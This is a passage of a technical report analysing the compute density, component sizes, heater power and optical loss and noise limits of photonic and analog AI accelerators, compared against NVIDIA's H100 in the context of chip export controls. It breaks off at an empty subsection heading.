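# Device Footprint and Density Limits of Mature-Node Photonic and Analog AI Accelerators

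## What photonic and analog accelerators are and how density is measured

Photonic and analog accelerators are chips that do the main arithmetic of neural networks with light or electric currents instead of digital logic. In a photonic accelerator, beams of light pass through an array of small optical devices that each dim or mix the beams by a set amount. In an analog in-memory accelerator, currents flow through a grid of memory cells and add up on the wires that the cells share. Factories can make much of both on older production lines, which export controls restrict less than the lines that make the newest graphics processors (GPUs), the chips behind most large AI models. Photonic and analog accelerators have therefore drawn interest as a way to bypass the controls by obtaining AI computing capacity comparable to that of controlled chips without those chips or the factories that make them.

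The main objection to photonic and analog accelerators is that they tend to perform less computation per square millimetre than a modern GPU. Optical devices are far larger than transistors. Analog memory cells can be small, but their results are imprecise and they need a lot of surrounding circuitry. The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts, which varies widely between published figures.

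### Multiplying a matrix by a vector

A neural network layer stores its weights, the numbers that training produces, in a table called a matrix. Its input is a list of numbers called a vector, and most of the layer's work is multiplying the matrix by the vector. For example, if the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (3, 4) and the vector is (5, 6), the first output is 2×5 + 1×6 = 16 and the second is 3×5 + 4×6 = 39. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition to a running total, which together are called a multiply-accumulate (MAC). Engineers usually count a MAC as two operations, so this example takes four MACs, or eight operations.

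Real layers have thousands of rows and columns, and the number of operations grows with the product of the two. Demirkiran, Eris and colleagues (2021) report in *An Electro-Photonic System for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks* that matrix multiplication accounts for more than 90% of all operations in a deep network. A chip that does only matrix multiplication well would therefore still be useful.

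One optical design uses a mesh of Mach-Zehnder interferometers (MZIs). An MZI splits light into two arms, delays the light in one arm with a phase shifter, and recombines the two, so the waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on the delay. This multiplies the amplitudes of two incoming beams, a and b, by a 2×2 matrix. The outgoing beams have amplitudes a·sin φ + b·cos φ and a·cos φ − b·sin φ, where φ is the phase difference between the arms. With φ at 30 degrees, the four matrix weights are 0.5, 0.87, 0.87 and −0.5.

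A single MZI has only one setting, though, and an arbitrary 2×2 matrix has four independent numbers. Designers therefore use the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into a rotation (or reflection), a scaling and another rotation. For the matrix above, the two scaling factors are about 5.4 and 0.93. Passive optics can dim light but not amplify it, so a controller divides both factors by 5.4, sets two attenuators to the results, 1 and 0.17, and multiplies the output by 5.4. One MZI on each side of the attenuators performs the rotations, which makes four devices for four weights. In general, an m×m matrix needs m(m−1)/2 MZIs for each rotation plus m attenuators, or m² devices in all (Demirkiran et al.).

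Another optical design puts each input number on its own wavelength. A microring resonator, a small loop of waveguide beside the main channel, dims one wavelength in proportion to a weight, and a light detector at the end adds up the power of all the wavelengths. Rings are smaller than MZIs but harder to keep stable.

The electrical counterpart is the crossbar, a grid of row and column wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance, which is how readily it lets current through. If two rows carry voltages of 5 and 6 units, cells with conductances of 2 and 1 in the first column pass currents of 10 and 6 by Ohm's law, and the column wire collects a total of 16. At the same time, cells with conductances of 3 and 4 in the second column produce a total of 39. The main attraction is that the weights don't have to be fetched from a separate memory. Each negative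 weight requires a second cell, whose current the circuit subtracts.

Because the rest of the computer is digital, every input to a photonic array or crossbar has to pass through a digital-to-analog converter (DAC), and every output through an analog-to-digital converter (ADC).

### Process nodes and the density of digital chips

Digital chips became dense in a different way, by shrinking the transistor. Smaller transistors leave room for more multipliers in the same area. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, such as 28 nm or 4 nm. The name once described a physical dimension, but TechSpot explains that it is now closer to a marketing label. Labels from different makers are not directly comparable, but a smaller number from the same maker still means a real gain in density. According to *AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown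 University, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years from the 1960s until the 2010s, and the pace has since slowed.

Transistor density in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs rose about 7.4 times between the 28 nm Tesla M40 and the 4 nm H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* lists 8 billion transistors on 601 mm² for the M40 and 80 billion on 814 mm² for the H100, which works out to 13 million and 98 million transistors per square millimetre.

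Designers often have little room to enlarge a GPU instead, because its die (the single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) is already close to the largest area that the patterning equipment can expose at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). An older factory also can't simply print the newer design, because engineers lay out each chip for one particular node (IAPS, *How AI Chips Are Made*).

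Throughput per unit area depends on chip design as well as transistor size. Between NVIDIA's A100, on a 7 nm process, and the H100, transistor density rose about 1.5 times, while 8-bit throughput per square millimetre rose about 3.2 times. NVIDIA attributes the increase to more processing blocks, faster clocks and a redesigned matrix unit that does twice the work per cycle. Some of the increase came with the new node, but some came from design knowledge that remains available for digital chips at mature nodes (28 nm or older).

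Photonics gains much less from finer patterning than electronics does, because the wavelength of light limits how small an optical device can be. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* that fabricated optical components are typically orders of magnitude larger than transistors. An old production line is therefore less of a handicap for the optical part of a chip.

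### The density formula

Compute density is the number of operations a chip performs per second, divided by its area. The usual unit is TOPS/mm², trillions of operations per second per square millimetre. For an array that multiplies a whole matrix in every clock cycle:

compute density = array cells × 2 × clock rate × parallel channels ÷ area

The factor of 2 is included because each MAC counts as two operations. Parallel channels are separate input vectors processed by the same cells at the same time, for example on different wavelengths. *Hardware-Efficient Photonic Tensor Core* (2025) applies the single-channel formula to a planned array of 48×48 cells at 10 GHz. This gives 48 × 48 × 2 × 10 billion operations per second, or about 46 TOPS. The stated density of 4.85 TOPS/mm² implies an area of about 9.5 mm².

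Under this formula, a large device can make up for its size by running faster or carrying more wavelengths. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Photonic matrix multiplication lights up photonic accelerator and beyond*, give the footprint of an MZI as more than 10,000 square micrometres, so at most 100 fit in a square millimetre. With one channel, those 100 devices deliver 0.2 TOPS/mm² at 1 GHz and 2 TOPS/mm² at 10 GHz. If four wavelengths could share every device without disturbing each other, the 10 GHz figure would rise to 8 TOPS/mm², which on paper is higher than that of any current GPU.

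The number of cells and the clock rate are not independent, because adding cells can slow the clock. *Hardware-Efficient Photonic Tensor Core* notes that a cycle has to last at least as long as a signal takes to get through the array, and that this delay grows with the size of the matrix. *TeMPO* (2024), which describes a photonic design for small devices, also caps the clock at the fastest rate its ADCs can sample and subtracts the time the circuit spends resetting.

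The formula does not account for precision. A 4-bit operation counts the same as an 8-bit one, although Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that halving the number of bits on a GPU usually doubles the throughput. A density figure means little without its number format or, for an analog device, its effective bits, the precision that remains after noise and distortion.

Density also depends on which area is used in the calculation. A core-only figure counts the optical or analog array but leaves out some of the converters, lasers, memory and control, while a full-chip figure counts everything in the package that the array needs to run. *Parallel convolution processing using an integrated photonic tensor core* (2020) reports 1.2 TOPS/mm² at 12 GHz with four inputs on separate wavelengths, and notes that this excludes the electronic control and the off-chip multiplexers. Many later comparisons set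 such figures beside GPU figures that include nearly everything. For instance, *M3ICRO* (2023) puts both photonic cores and NVIDIA's A100 at around 1 TOPS/mm², but the photonic entries are single 64×64 cores.

Demirkiran and colleagues objected early to measuring only the compute core. Light is poorly suited to storing data and to the nonlinear steps between matrix multiplications, so a working accelerator also needs a substantial electronic chip. They concluded that claims of trillions of inferences per second "are not realistic when considering the system as a whole". Several of them worked at Lightmatter, which makes photonic chips, so their warning is hard to attribute to hostility toward photonics. Zhu and colleagues, who are also broadly optimistic about photonics, find that published photonic results span orders of magnitude, largely because researchers assume different precision,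 workloads and overheads.

Reported figures can also differ by a factor of two, depending on whether a multiply-accumulate (MAC) counts as one operation or two. Zhou and colleagues tabulate densities in MACs, so their 0.58 for Google's TPU, a digital AI chip, becomes 1.16 in TOPS/mm². Demirkiran and colleagues credit a 100×100 array at gigahertz rates with 10 TOPS, where the usual convention of two operations per MAC would give 20. Neither is an error, but putting such figures in one chart without converting them understates some chips' performance by half.

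### The H100 and the reference cluster

This report uses NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, as its baseline. In its technical introduction to the chip, NVIDIA (2022) gave a die area of 814 mm² and a preliminary throughput of 2,000 TOPS for 8-bit integers (INT8). NVIDIA's current product page lists 3,958 INT8 TOPS at up to 700 W for the SXM version, which is made for large servers.

The higher number assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip zeros if at least two of every four consecutive values are zero. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the specifications are half as high without sparsity. Dense throughput is therefore 1,979 TOPS, the figure that *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (2026) also uses. Dividing by 814 mm² gives 2.4 TOPS/mm². The sparse figure would give 4.9 TOPS/mm², so a comparison that mixed the two would be wrong by a factor of two.

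The 2.4 is close to a full-chip figure. The die includes caches, memory controllers, scheduling logic and the 12 of its 144 processing blocks that the SXM version does not use. The figure excludes the five stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the die in the package, so a fair comparison must also exclude the rival chip's external memory. It is also a peak that real workloads may not reach. Real workloads may also fall short of the peak figures for photonic and analog chips, since an array does no useful work while new weights are loading.

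The reference cluster is 100,000 of these GPUs.

| | One H100 | Reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Dense INT8 throughput | 1,979 TOPS | 198 million TOPS |
| Area of GPU dies | 814 mm² | 81.4 m² |
| Maximum GPU power | 700 W | 70 MW |

The power figure covers only the GPUs, not the rest of the servers, the network or the cooling. The cluster's peak 8-bit throughput is about 13 times that of the 25,000 A100s on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. The cluster is large but no longer exceptional. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, estimates that NVIDIA shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, and mentions a planned system with 400,000 chips of the generation after the H100.

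The H100 is no longer NVIDIA's best chip. Its successor, the B200, reaches 4,500 INT8 TOPS at 1,000 W, so using the H100 as the baseline somewhat favours the alternatives. But the H100 has a published die size, which is needed to calculate density, and it is clearly subject to export controls. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that it exceeds the performance threshold in the export rules almost tenfold.

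### The dispute

Zhu and colleagues argue that photonics shouldn't be judged by component count, because light's bandwidth lets many channels share one large device. Others think the density gap rules out frontier use. *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* also supports them on energy, reporting that cores that reuse their devices across space, time and wavelength match the efficiency of 8-bit digital chips only at 2 effective bits. Still others consider the debate irrelevant, since a country without advanced factories could make older digital chips instead.

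The evidence comes from single-device measurements, the theory of loss and noise, data on converter circuits, finished chips, whole-system simulations, and factory supply figures. For density, finished chips deserve the most weight because their area and speed are measured, while simulations depend on assumed device sizes. But finished chips are few and mostly small, so any estimate at the scale of 100,000 GPUs must also use the other evidence.

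## Measured size and heat of optical components

A photonic core needs roughly one optical device for every weight it holds, so the size of that device limits the core's density. The smallest common devices are about 16 µm across, and the largest are well over a millimetre long. Many also need a heater, and heat limits how closely they can be packed.

### Why waveguides do not shrink with the process node

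A waveguide is a strip of silicon inside a layer of glass. Light stays in the strip because silicon has a much higher refractive index than glass, so it slows light more. Most of these devices use infrared light with a wavelength of 1,550 nm in air, which shortens to about 450 nm in silicon because silicon's index is about 3.5. If the strip is much narrower than this shorter wavelength, most of the light spills into the glass. The waveguides in *TeMPO* are 480 nm wide and 220 nm thick, and they would have to be about that size on any production line, whether 90 nm or 4 nm.

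Even in a wide enough strip, some light travels just outside the silicon, so two waveguides that run close together exchange light. In simulations for *TeMPO*, half the light crossed a 200 nm gap within 14.6 µm. Designers use this effect to split beams, but waveguides that must stay separate need a gap of a micrometre or more. Waveguides also can't turn sharply, because light escapes from a tight bend, so silicon rings typically have a radius of 5 to 10 µm.

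The longest devices are long because silicon's refractive index changes only slightly with voltage. To switch an MZI fully from one output to the other, a phase shifter has to delay the light in one arm by half a wavelength. The change in index multiplied by the phase shifter's length must therefore equal half the wavelength in air, or 0.775 µm. A fast silicon modulator typically changes the index by well under 0.001. A change of 0.0005 requires a phase shifter 1.55 mm long.

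Heat has a stronger effect. *Efficient, Compact and Low Loss Thermo-Optic Phase Shifter in Silicon* (Harris, Ma and colleagues, 2014) reports a heated phase shifter only 61.6 µm long. Silicon's refractive index rises by 0.000186 per °C, so by the same formula the waveguide has to warm by about 68 °C for a half-wave shift.

Finer lithography mainly improves accuracy and doesn't make the waveguide itself smaller. One component in *TeMPO* creates a fixed quarter-wave shift by making one arm 488 nm wide and the other 472 nm. If the wider arm is 2 nm too wide and the narrower arm 2 nm too narrow, the shift is 27% too large, and a heater needs about 5 mW to correct it. Finer lithography also lets designers divide a device into more separately controlled segments, which matters for some of the compact designs below.

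### Device dimensions

*Integrated multi-operand optical neurons for scalable and hardware-efficient deep learning* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) lists the dimensions of standard components from AIM Photonics, a US foundry. Most of the figures below come from that list. Loss is in decibels (dB), where 3 dB means half the light is lost and 10 dB means 90% is lost.

| Component | Size | Area | Loss | Source |
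|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electro-optic MZI | 1,600 × 460 µm | 736,000 µm² | 3 dB | Feng and colleagues |
| Thermo-optic MZI | 550 × 127 µm | 70,000 µm² | 1 dB | Feng and colleagues |
| Plasmonic MZI | about 220 × 100 µm | 22,000 µm² | 11.2 dB | Feng and colleagues |
| Microring filter | 16 × 16 µm | 256 µm² | 0.25 dB | Feng and colleagues |
| Slow-light phase shifter | 150 µm long | not given | 6.4 dB (whole modulator) | *TeMPO* |
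| Heated phase shifter | 61.6 µm long | not given | 0.23 dB | Harris and colleagues |

The plasmonic device squeezes light against metal, which makes it small but very lossy. Two other types of modulator are common in optical communications. Electro-absorption modulators, which dim light directly instead of shifting its phase, are usually tens of micrometres long, but they also absorb some light even when fully open. Lithium niobate modulators are fast and respond cleanly to voltage, but they are typically several millimetres long. The review *Integrated photonic computing* (2026) identifies footprint as their main constraint, and *400-Gbps/λ Ultrafast Silicon Microring Modulator for Scalable Optical Compute Interconnects* (2025) notes that they fit poorly with standard chip fabrication.

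All of these components are very large by electronic standards, as *Beyond Silicon* (2026) also notes. At the H100's density of 98 million transistors per square millimetre, one thermo-optic MZI takes up the area of nearly 7 million transistors, and one microring takes up the area of about 25,000. A digital 8-bit multiplier with its adder needs only a few thousand transistors.

### From one device to a whole array

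An N×N matrix takes N² devices in a mesh of MZIs. A crossbar or a bank of rings takes the same number, one per weight. A 128×128 matrix therefore takes 16,384 devices, plus 128 fast modulators to encode the inputs. The layouts differ more in how many devices the light must pass through in sequence. In a 128×128 mesh, light passes through about 257 devices, and each absorbs some of it.

Building the 16,384 devices as the foundry's thermo-optic MZIs would take 1,144 mm², more than the whole H100 die. The fast electro-optic version would take about 12,000 mm². Rings would take only 4.2 mm², which explains much of their appeal.

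*TeMPO* uses 2N modulators instead of N². It places them at the edges of the grid, N for each of the two matrices, and splits their light across N² small units that each contain a coupler, a fixed phase shifter and two detectors. The coupler measures 6.5 × 31 µm. A 128×128 grid would need only 256 large modulators, but the laser has to supply light to all 16,384 units and the electronics have to send both matrices again in every cycle.

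Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that each 128×128 core in Lightmatter's processor measures 14 × 24.96 mm, or 349 mm². That is about 21,000 µm² per cell, less than a third of the area of a foundry thermo-optic MZI. Lightmatter must therefore be using a considerably more compact device, and foundry dimensions probably overstate the area a custom design needs.

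But 21,000 µm² is also more than eight times the figure in Lightmatter's earlier slides. *Silicon Photonics for Artificial Intelligence Acceleration*, Ramey's talk at the 2020 Hot Chips conference, gave the area of a photonic compute cell as 2,500 µm², the same as for a digital one. The smaller figure covers only the optical cell, while the larger is based on the 349 mm² core, which includes all the photonic parts and the mixed-signal circuits that run them.

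The same slides contain a similar gap. Mars, the chip Ramey presented, had a 64×64 photonic core of 150 mm² on a 90 nm process, or 36,600 µm² per cell. Cells of 2,500 µm² would fill only 7% of that core. The rest has to hold what a single-device measurement leaves out, such as input modulators, detectors, wiring, contact pads and the empty space between parts. Lightelligence's 64×64 chip has more than 16,000 photonic components for its 4,096 weights, or about four per weight (Dumé).

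A chip can run much slower than its individual devices. Ramey's slides rated the single cell at 20 GHz but the Mars core at 1 GHz. A good result on one device is also weak evidence that thousands of them will be consistent. Harris and colleagues measured 21 copies of their phase shifter across one wafer and found an average loss of 0.23 dB with a spread of 0.13 dB, more than half the average. That spread matters little for a single device, but it matters in a mesh because the paths need to match.

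Larger arrays should use area better, because most of the converters sit along the edges and their number grows with N instead of N². Lightmatter's team believes its architecture could reach 512×512 on a single die, but this looks difficult. Such an array has 262,144 cells, so on a die the size of the H100, each could take up only 3,100 µm², including its share of everything else on the die. If the optical cell really is 2,500 µm², the cells alone would cover 655 mm² and leave about 160 mm² for the rest. By the same estimate, the existing core would have about 308 mm² left over, with only a quarter as many inputs and outputs.

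### Heater power

Most programmable photonic circuits set their weights with heaters. A current warms a strip of metal or doped silicon beside the waveguide and must keep flowing to hold the weight. The heater built by Harris and colleagues needs 24.8 mW for a half-wave shift. If all 16,384 heaters in a 128×128 array held that shift, they would draw 406 W. Real weights vary, so the average draw might be half that.

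At a 1 GHz clock, the array would deliver about 33 TOPS. An H100 uses about 12 W for that much 8-bit work. A faster clock would make the array more competitive, since the heaters draw the same power at any clock rate. But even at 10 GHz and half power, the heaters alone would use more power than the GPU does for the same work.

*Silicon photonic modulator circuit with programmable intensity and phase modulation response* (2025) describes more efficient phase shifters that are undercut, meaning the silicon below them is etched away to keep the heat near the waveguide. They need 3.68 mW for a half-wave shift, or 60 W for the full array at the same setting. At 10 GHz this would be about half of what an H100 uses for the same work, not counting lasers and converters.

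The best device in a comparison by Harris and colleagues needs only 0.49 mW. It is suspended in air, 1,000 µm long and slow, taking 144 microseconds to respond against 2.7 for their own. The trade-off follows from a simple relation:

power for a half-wave shift = heat capacity × temperature rise ÷ response time

A well-insulated heater loses heat slowly, so it needs little power but takes a long time to cool. The suspended device uses about 50 times less power than the compact one and is about 54 times slower. A shorter device has less material to heat, but it must get hotter to produce the same shift.

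Even a fast heater is slow by computing standards. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir, 2026) gives a settling time of 1 to 10 microseconds. A 10 GHz core could process 10,000 to 100,000 input vectors in that time. Heaters therefore suit weight-stationary designs, which keep the same weights in the array while many inputs pass through.

### Thermal crosstalk and its remedies

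Heat also spreads to neighbouring devices and shifts their phase, an effect called thermal crosstalk. *Low power reconfigurability and reduced crosstalk in integrated photonic circuits* (2020) reports measurements on MZIs 127 µm apart in laser-written glass circuits. With air-filled trenches 300 µm deep between the devices, a 2π phase shift in one MZI shifted its neighbour by 3.7% as much, or 0.23 radians. For waveguides on thin bridges, the crosstalk was 4.3%.

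8-bit control over a full wave means steps of 0.025 radians. An error of a few per cent would therefore put the neighbouring device off by about nine steps, and a device between two such heaters off by about eighteen.

Trenches also take up space and don't block all the heat. *Resource-efficient crosstalk mitigation for the high-fidelity operation of photonic integrated circuits* (2025) includes a simulation of waveguides 45 µm apart with trenches 200 µm deep. The trenches confined most of the heat to the column under each heater, but some still reached the neighbours through the silicon below.

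Undercutting works better. In the 2025 modulator circuit with undercut heaters, running a neighbouring phase shifter at 30 mW, enough for about eight half-wave shifts, had a negligible effect. But undercutting also slows the heater and weakens the chip mechanically. *Mid-infrared 2D nonredundant optical phased array of mirror emitters* (2024) gives an example in a different material, indium phosphide, and at a longer wavelength. Trenches along 80% of each phase shifter cut the power for a full-wave shift from nearly 500 mW to about 250 mW. The designers left the other 20% intact to keep the devices from breaking. A complete undercut brought the power below 100 mW.

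A third option is to accept the crosstalk and correct for it. Harris and colleagues placed waveguides 1 to 32 µm from a heater and found that the unwanted shift grew almost in proportion to the heater's power. This makes the effect easy to model, so a controller can measure how much each heater disturbs each waveguide and solve a set of linear equations for the right settings. A 128×128 array has about 268 million pairs of heater and waveguide, although most are too far apart to matter. However, heaters can't cool a waveguide that its neighbours have made too warm. Its own heater has to warm it further, until its phase reaches the equivalent point one full wave later, which uses more power.

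Designers can also replace heaters with phase-change materials, which switch between two solid states with different optical properties and hold their setting without power. Jahannia and colleagues give a writing time of 10 to 100 nanoseconds, far faster than a heater, but a lifetime of only about 1 million to 100 million writes. A chip that changed its weights every millisecond would wear out in about 17 minutes to 28 hours. The write limit wouldn't matter for a chip that keeps the same weights for months.

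Mars used another method, bending the waveguide slightly with an electric charge. According to Ramey, this has low loss, uses almost no power to hold a setting and can switch at hundreds of megahertz. Those figures make it the most attractive of the alternatives, but they come from the company's own slides.

### Temperature and microrings

Rings save the most area but are the hardest to keep at the right temperature. A ring affects only light at its resonant wavelength, which drifts by up to about 0.1 nm per °C. Silicon's thermal coefficient alone implies about 0.07 nm. A resonance is often only 0.1 or 0.2 nm wide, so a change of 2 °C can shift it completely off its channel.

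Analog weights are far more sensitive than that. If the weight depends on where the light falls on the slope of a resonance 0.2 nm wide, one step in 256 corresponds to a shift of less than 0.001 nm, which a temperature change of about a hundredth of a degree would cause. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) notes that optical absorption also shifts the resonance, so a ring's setting depends on the brightness of its input.

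Each ring needs a heater and a feedback circuit to keep it tuned. Ring modulators still work well in communications, with bandwidths of 49 GHz, but a data link needs only a few rings per channel and can tolerate some error as long as its handful of signal levels remain distinguishable. A 128×128 weight bank needs 16,384 precisely tuned rings, and the control circuits could easily take up more area than the rings themselves, which occupy 4.2 mm².

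### Attempts to make devices smaller

To save area, Feng and colleagues divided the phase shifter of an MZI into several segments, each with its own signal. The phase shifts add up as light passes through, so a single device can sum several products. Their four-segment version identified digits in street photographs with 85.9% accuracy at 4-bit control, compared with 90.6% for the same network on an ordinary computer.

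A projected version with 128 segments would replace 16,384 MZIs with 128, but the total area would shrink only about sixfold, because each new device is fast, electro-optic and nearly 3 mm long. The segments look feasible, since other researchers have fitted 32 into a ring of 10 µm radius on a 45 nm process.

The device's output follows the cosine of the sum rather than the sum, so engineers have to train networks specifically for this hardware. A more serious limitation is that the optical device only did the addition in the experiment, while a microcontroller supplied signals that already represented the products of weights and inputs. Feng and colleagues suggest programmable resistors for the multiplication, but those would need additional area. Zhu and colleagues report that similar experiments with rings have reached comparable or better accuracy with fewer modulators.

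Slow-light modulators shrink the device instead. A fine grating along the waveguide slows the light, so it picks up its phase shift over a shorter distance. The phase shifter in *TeMPO* is 150 µm long, which makes the modulator about ten times the size of a ring but roughly a tenth the size of a standard foundry MZI. It also needs no thermal tuning. However, its loss is high, at 6.4 dB, which means that 77% of the light is lost in one device. The modulator was tested at 100 MHz, whereas the density of 1.2 TOPS/mm² claimed for the full design assumes 5 GHz. *TeMPO* describes that speed as feasible after further work on the electrodes and the grating, but at the tested speed the density would be 50 times lower.

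Diffractive networks remove most of the programmable parts by sending light through layers of fixed structures whose pattern performs the calculation. Zhu and colleagues note that the area of these networks grows in proportion to the number of inputs instead of its square. But a fixed pattern can't load new weights, so it is a poor substitute for a GPU.

### Neurophos

Neurophos, a startup in Austin, Texas, makes the boldest claim about size. In its funding announcement, Silicon Catalyst (2026), one of the company's backers, described more than a million optical elements on one chip and "a 10,000x miniaturization over previous photonic elements". The chip uses a metasurface, a sheet of resonators smaller than the wavelength of light. Mirrors project light onto the sheet from above, so each beam hits a weight once instead of travelling along a waveguide past many of them.

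Tom's Hardware's *Bill Gates-backed silicon photonics startup develops optical transistors* gives the size of the planned 1,000×1,000 array as about 25 mm², or 25 µm² per cell. How much smaller this is than other optical components depends on the component. One 10,000 times larger than the cell would occupy 250,000 µm², which is reasonable for the 2 mm modulator that CEO Patrick Bowen uses as his benchmark. A foundry thermo-optic MZI is about 2,800 times larger than the cell, and a microring is about 10 times larger.

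In an earlier interview, reproduced in Yole Group's *Can metamaterials revolutionize optical computing*, Bowen gave the size of a standard MZI as only 200 × 20 µm and claimed an element 8,000 times smaller, which would be about 0.5 µm². Presumably he meant a single resonator, and a matrix cell might contain dozens of them.

Even a tenfold advantage over rings would be a major advance if the cells worked at full speed. A million cells at the planned 56 GHz would perform 112,000 TOPS in 25 mm², or about 4,500 TOPS/mm² at 4-bit precision, compared with 2.4 TOPS/mm² for the H100 at 8 bits. This figure covers only the core and leaves out the converters for 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs at 56 GHz, the separate photonic chip that supplies the light, and a digital chip with memory and processing units. Only the inputs would change at 56 GHz. Bowen put the switching speed of the metasurface, which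 holds the weights, at around 1 MHz.

Neurophos's published specifications are not quite consistent. XPU.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* (2026) reports a rating of 2,000 petaflops for a server with eight modules, or 250 petaflops per module. A single 1,024×1,024 array at 56 GHz would deliver 117 petaflops. Each module may contain two arrays, or each array may carry two channels, but Neurophos has not explained the discrepancy and has withheld details of the metasurface.

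Neurophos describes its metasurface, the part that does the multiplying, as compatible with standard processes of 28 nm and below. If it works, older factories could make it.

Harold reports in *Neurophos* that the company has demonstrated key parts of the optical core in silicon, but the announcements so far give no measured loss, precision or yield for a million-cell array. Nathan Kundtz, the company's chief technology officer, writes in a talk abstract, *Why the Time for Optical Compute has Arrived* (2026), that optical matrix multiplication has never been commercially competitive despite demonstrations since the 1980s. Kundtz describes putting millions of modulators on a die as necessary but not sufficient.

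The schedule may also be slipping. In January 2026, *Neurophos raises $110M for photonic chips based around metamaterial modulators* (2026) reported that customers would be able to evaluate hardware that year, with commercial systems and a production ramp in 2028. In September, Neurophos (2026) still planned to open a facility for low-rate initial production by the end of the year. In the abstract, Kundtz now promises partner customers engineering samples at the end of 2028, so volume production would probably begin in 2029 or later.

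## Loss and noise theory for optical matrices

Neurophos has yet to publish its loss figure, which matters as much as the size of its cells. Every optical device absorbs or scatters some light. A larger matrix usually sends light through more devices and divides it among more detectors. Because each detector needs a minimum amount of light for a given precision, these losses and divisions limit the dimension of an optical matrix, often to a few dozen rows.

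### The link budget

Loss in decibels is 10·log₁₀(power in ÷ power out), so losses in series add. For example, two devices in series that each lose 3 dB lose 6 dB in total. Absolute power is measured in dBm, or decibels relative to 1 mW, so 10 dBm is 10 mW and −20 dBm is 0.01 mW.

A link budget starts with the laser's power and subtracts every loss on the way to the detector. *Scaling Up Silicon Photonic-based Accelerators* (Al-Qadasi, Chrostowski and colleagues, 2021) calculates these budgets for MZI meshes and microring arrays. The table below applies the paper's microring figures to a 64×64 matrix, following a single wavelength from a 10 mW laser.

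| Step | Loss | Power left |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling from the laser to the chip | 1.6 dB | 6.9 mW |
| Ring modulator that encodes the input | 4 dB | 2.8 mW |
| Passing the other 63 input rings | 0.6 dB | 2.4 mW |
| Splitting among 64 rows | 18.1 dB | 0.037 mW |
| Weight ring and the 63 others in its row | 0.6 dB | 0.032 mW |
| Absorption and scattering in the waveguide | 0.4 dB | 0.029 mW |
| Allowance for crosstalk and other impairments | 4.8 dB | 0.0096 mW |

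About a thousandth of the light gets through. Some of these figures are favourable, since coupling can lose up to 3 dB, and the table omits waveguide crossings. Jahannia and colleagues put the loss at 0.02 to 0.1 dB per crossing, so a path with 64 crossings would lose another 1.3 to 6.4 dB.

### Splitting loss and device loss

Splitting is the largest item in the table. Sending one input to N rows gives each row 1/N of the light, a loss of 10·log₁₀N dB. Every row uses its share, so this light isn't wasted, but each detector receives less. Doubling the number of rows adds only 3 dB of loss.

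Losses inside a mesh of MZIs grow much faster. Light passes through about 2N devices in sequence, and each removes a fixed fraction of the remaining power, so the surviving power falls exponentially with N. The laser must also supply the mesh's N inputs, so the splitting loss applies as well. The next table assumes a loss of 0.1 dB per device. Its last column gives the number of photons that reach each detector in one cycle at 10 GHz for a 10 mW laser, ignoring all other losses.

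| N | Splitting loss | Loss in the mesh | Photons per detector per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 18.1 dB | 12.8 dB | 6,400 |
| 128 | 21.1 dB | 25.6 dB | 170 |
| 256 | 24.1 dB | 51.2 dB | 0.2 |

At N = 256, a given detector would receive no photons in most cycles. A stronger laser can't fix this, because a mesh of that size transmits only about one part in 130,000 of the light entering it.

The assumed 0.1 dB is also optimistic. Jahannia and colleagues give 0.2 to 0.5 dB per MZI stage, which would raise the loss in a 64-row mesh to between 26 and 64 dB. They put the practical loss budget without on-chip amplification at 15 to 20 dB and limit their own cores to 4×4. The 4×4 limit looks too cautious, because by their own numbers a 16×16 mesh loses about 6.5 dB in its devices and 12 dB in splitting, and the total of 18.5 dB is within their range.

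### Shot noise and the cost of a bit

The detector converts the remaining light into a number. Photons arrive at random times, so if a detector receives n photons per cycle on average, the count varies by about √n. This variation is called shot noise, and no detector can remove it from ordinary laser light.

A result good to b bits has to distinguish 2^b levels. If full brightness corresponds to n photons, neighbouring levels are n/2^b photons apart, and this gap should be at least as large as the noise:

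n/2^b ≥ √n, so n ≥ 2^(2b)

Four bits therefore need about 256 photons and eight bits about 65,500. Each extra bit requires four times as much light. *Photonic Neural Networks and Optics-informed Deep Learning Fundamentals* (Tsakyridis, Moralis-Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter noise criterion, which gives the same scaling but a higher count of about 6 × (2^b − 1)² photons, or 390,000 for eight bits.

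Zhu and colleagues use a different rule. In their formula, laser power is proportional to 2^b, so an extra bit only doubles it:

laser power = 10^((S + IL)/10) × 2^b ÷ η ÷ (1 − 10^(−ER/10))

S is the signal margin the receiver needs, IL is the total insertion loss in decibels, and η is the laser's efficiency. ER is the modulator's extinction ratio, the ratio of its brightest to its darkest output. A modulator that passes a tenth of the light when "off" raises the required power by 11%.

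Going from four to eight bits takes 16 times the power under this formula and 256 times under the shot-noise rule. Scaling by 2^b is right when the noise doesn't depend on the brightness of the light, because doubling the signal then doubles the number of distinguishable levels. Shot noise grows with the square root of the signal, so doubling the number of levels takes four times the light. The 2^b rule therefore suits a receiver with dim light and noisy electronics, but underestimates the power needed once there is enough light for shot noise to dominate.

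### Thermal noise in the receiver

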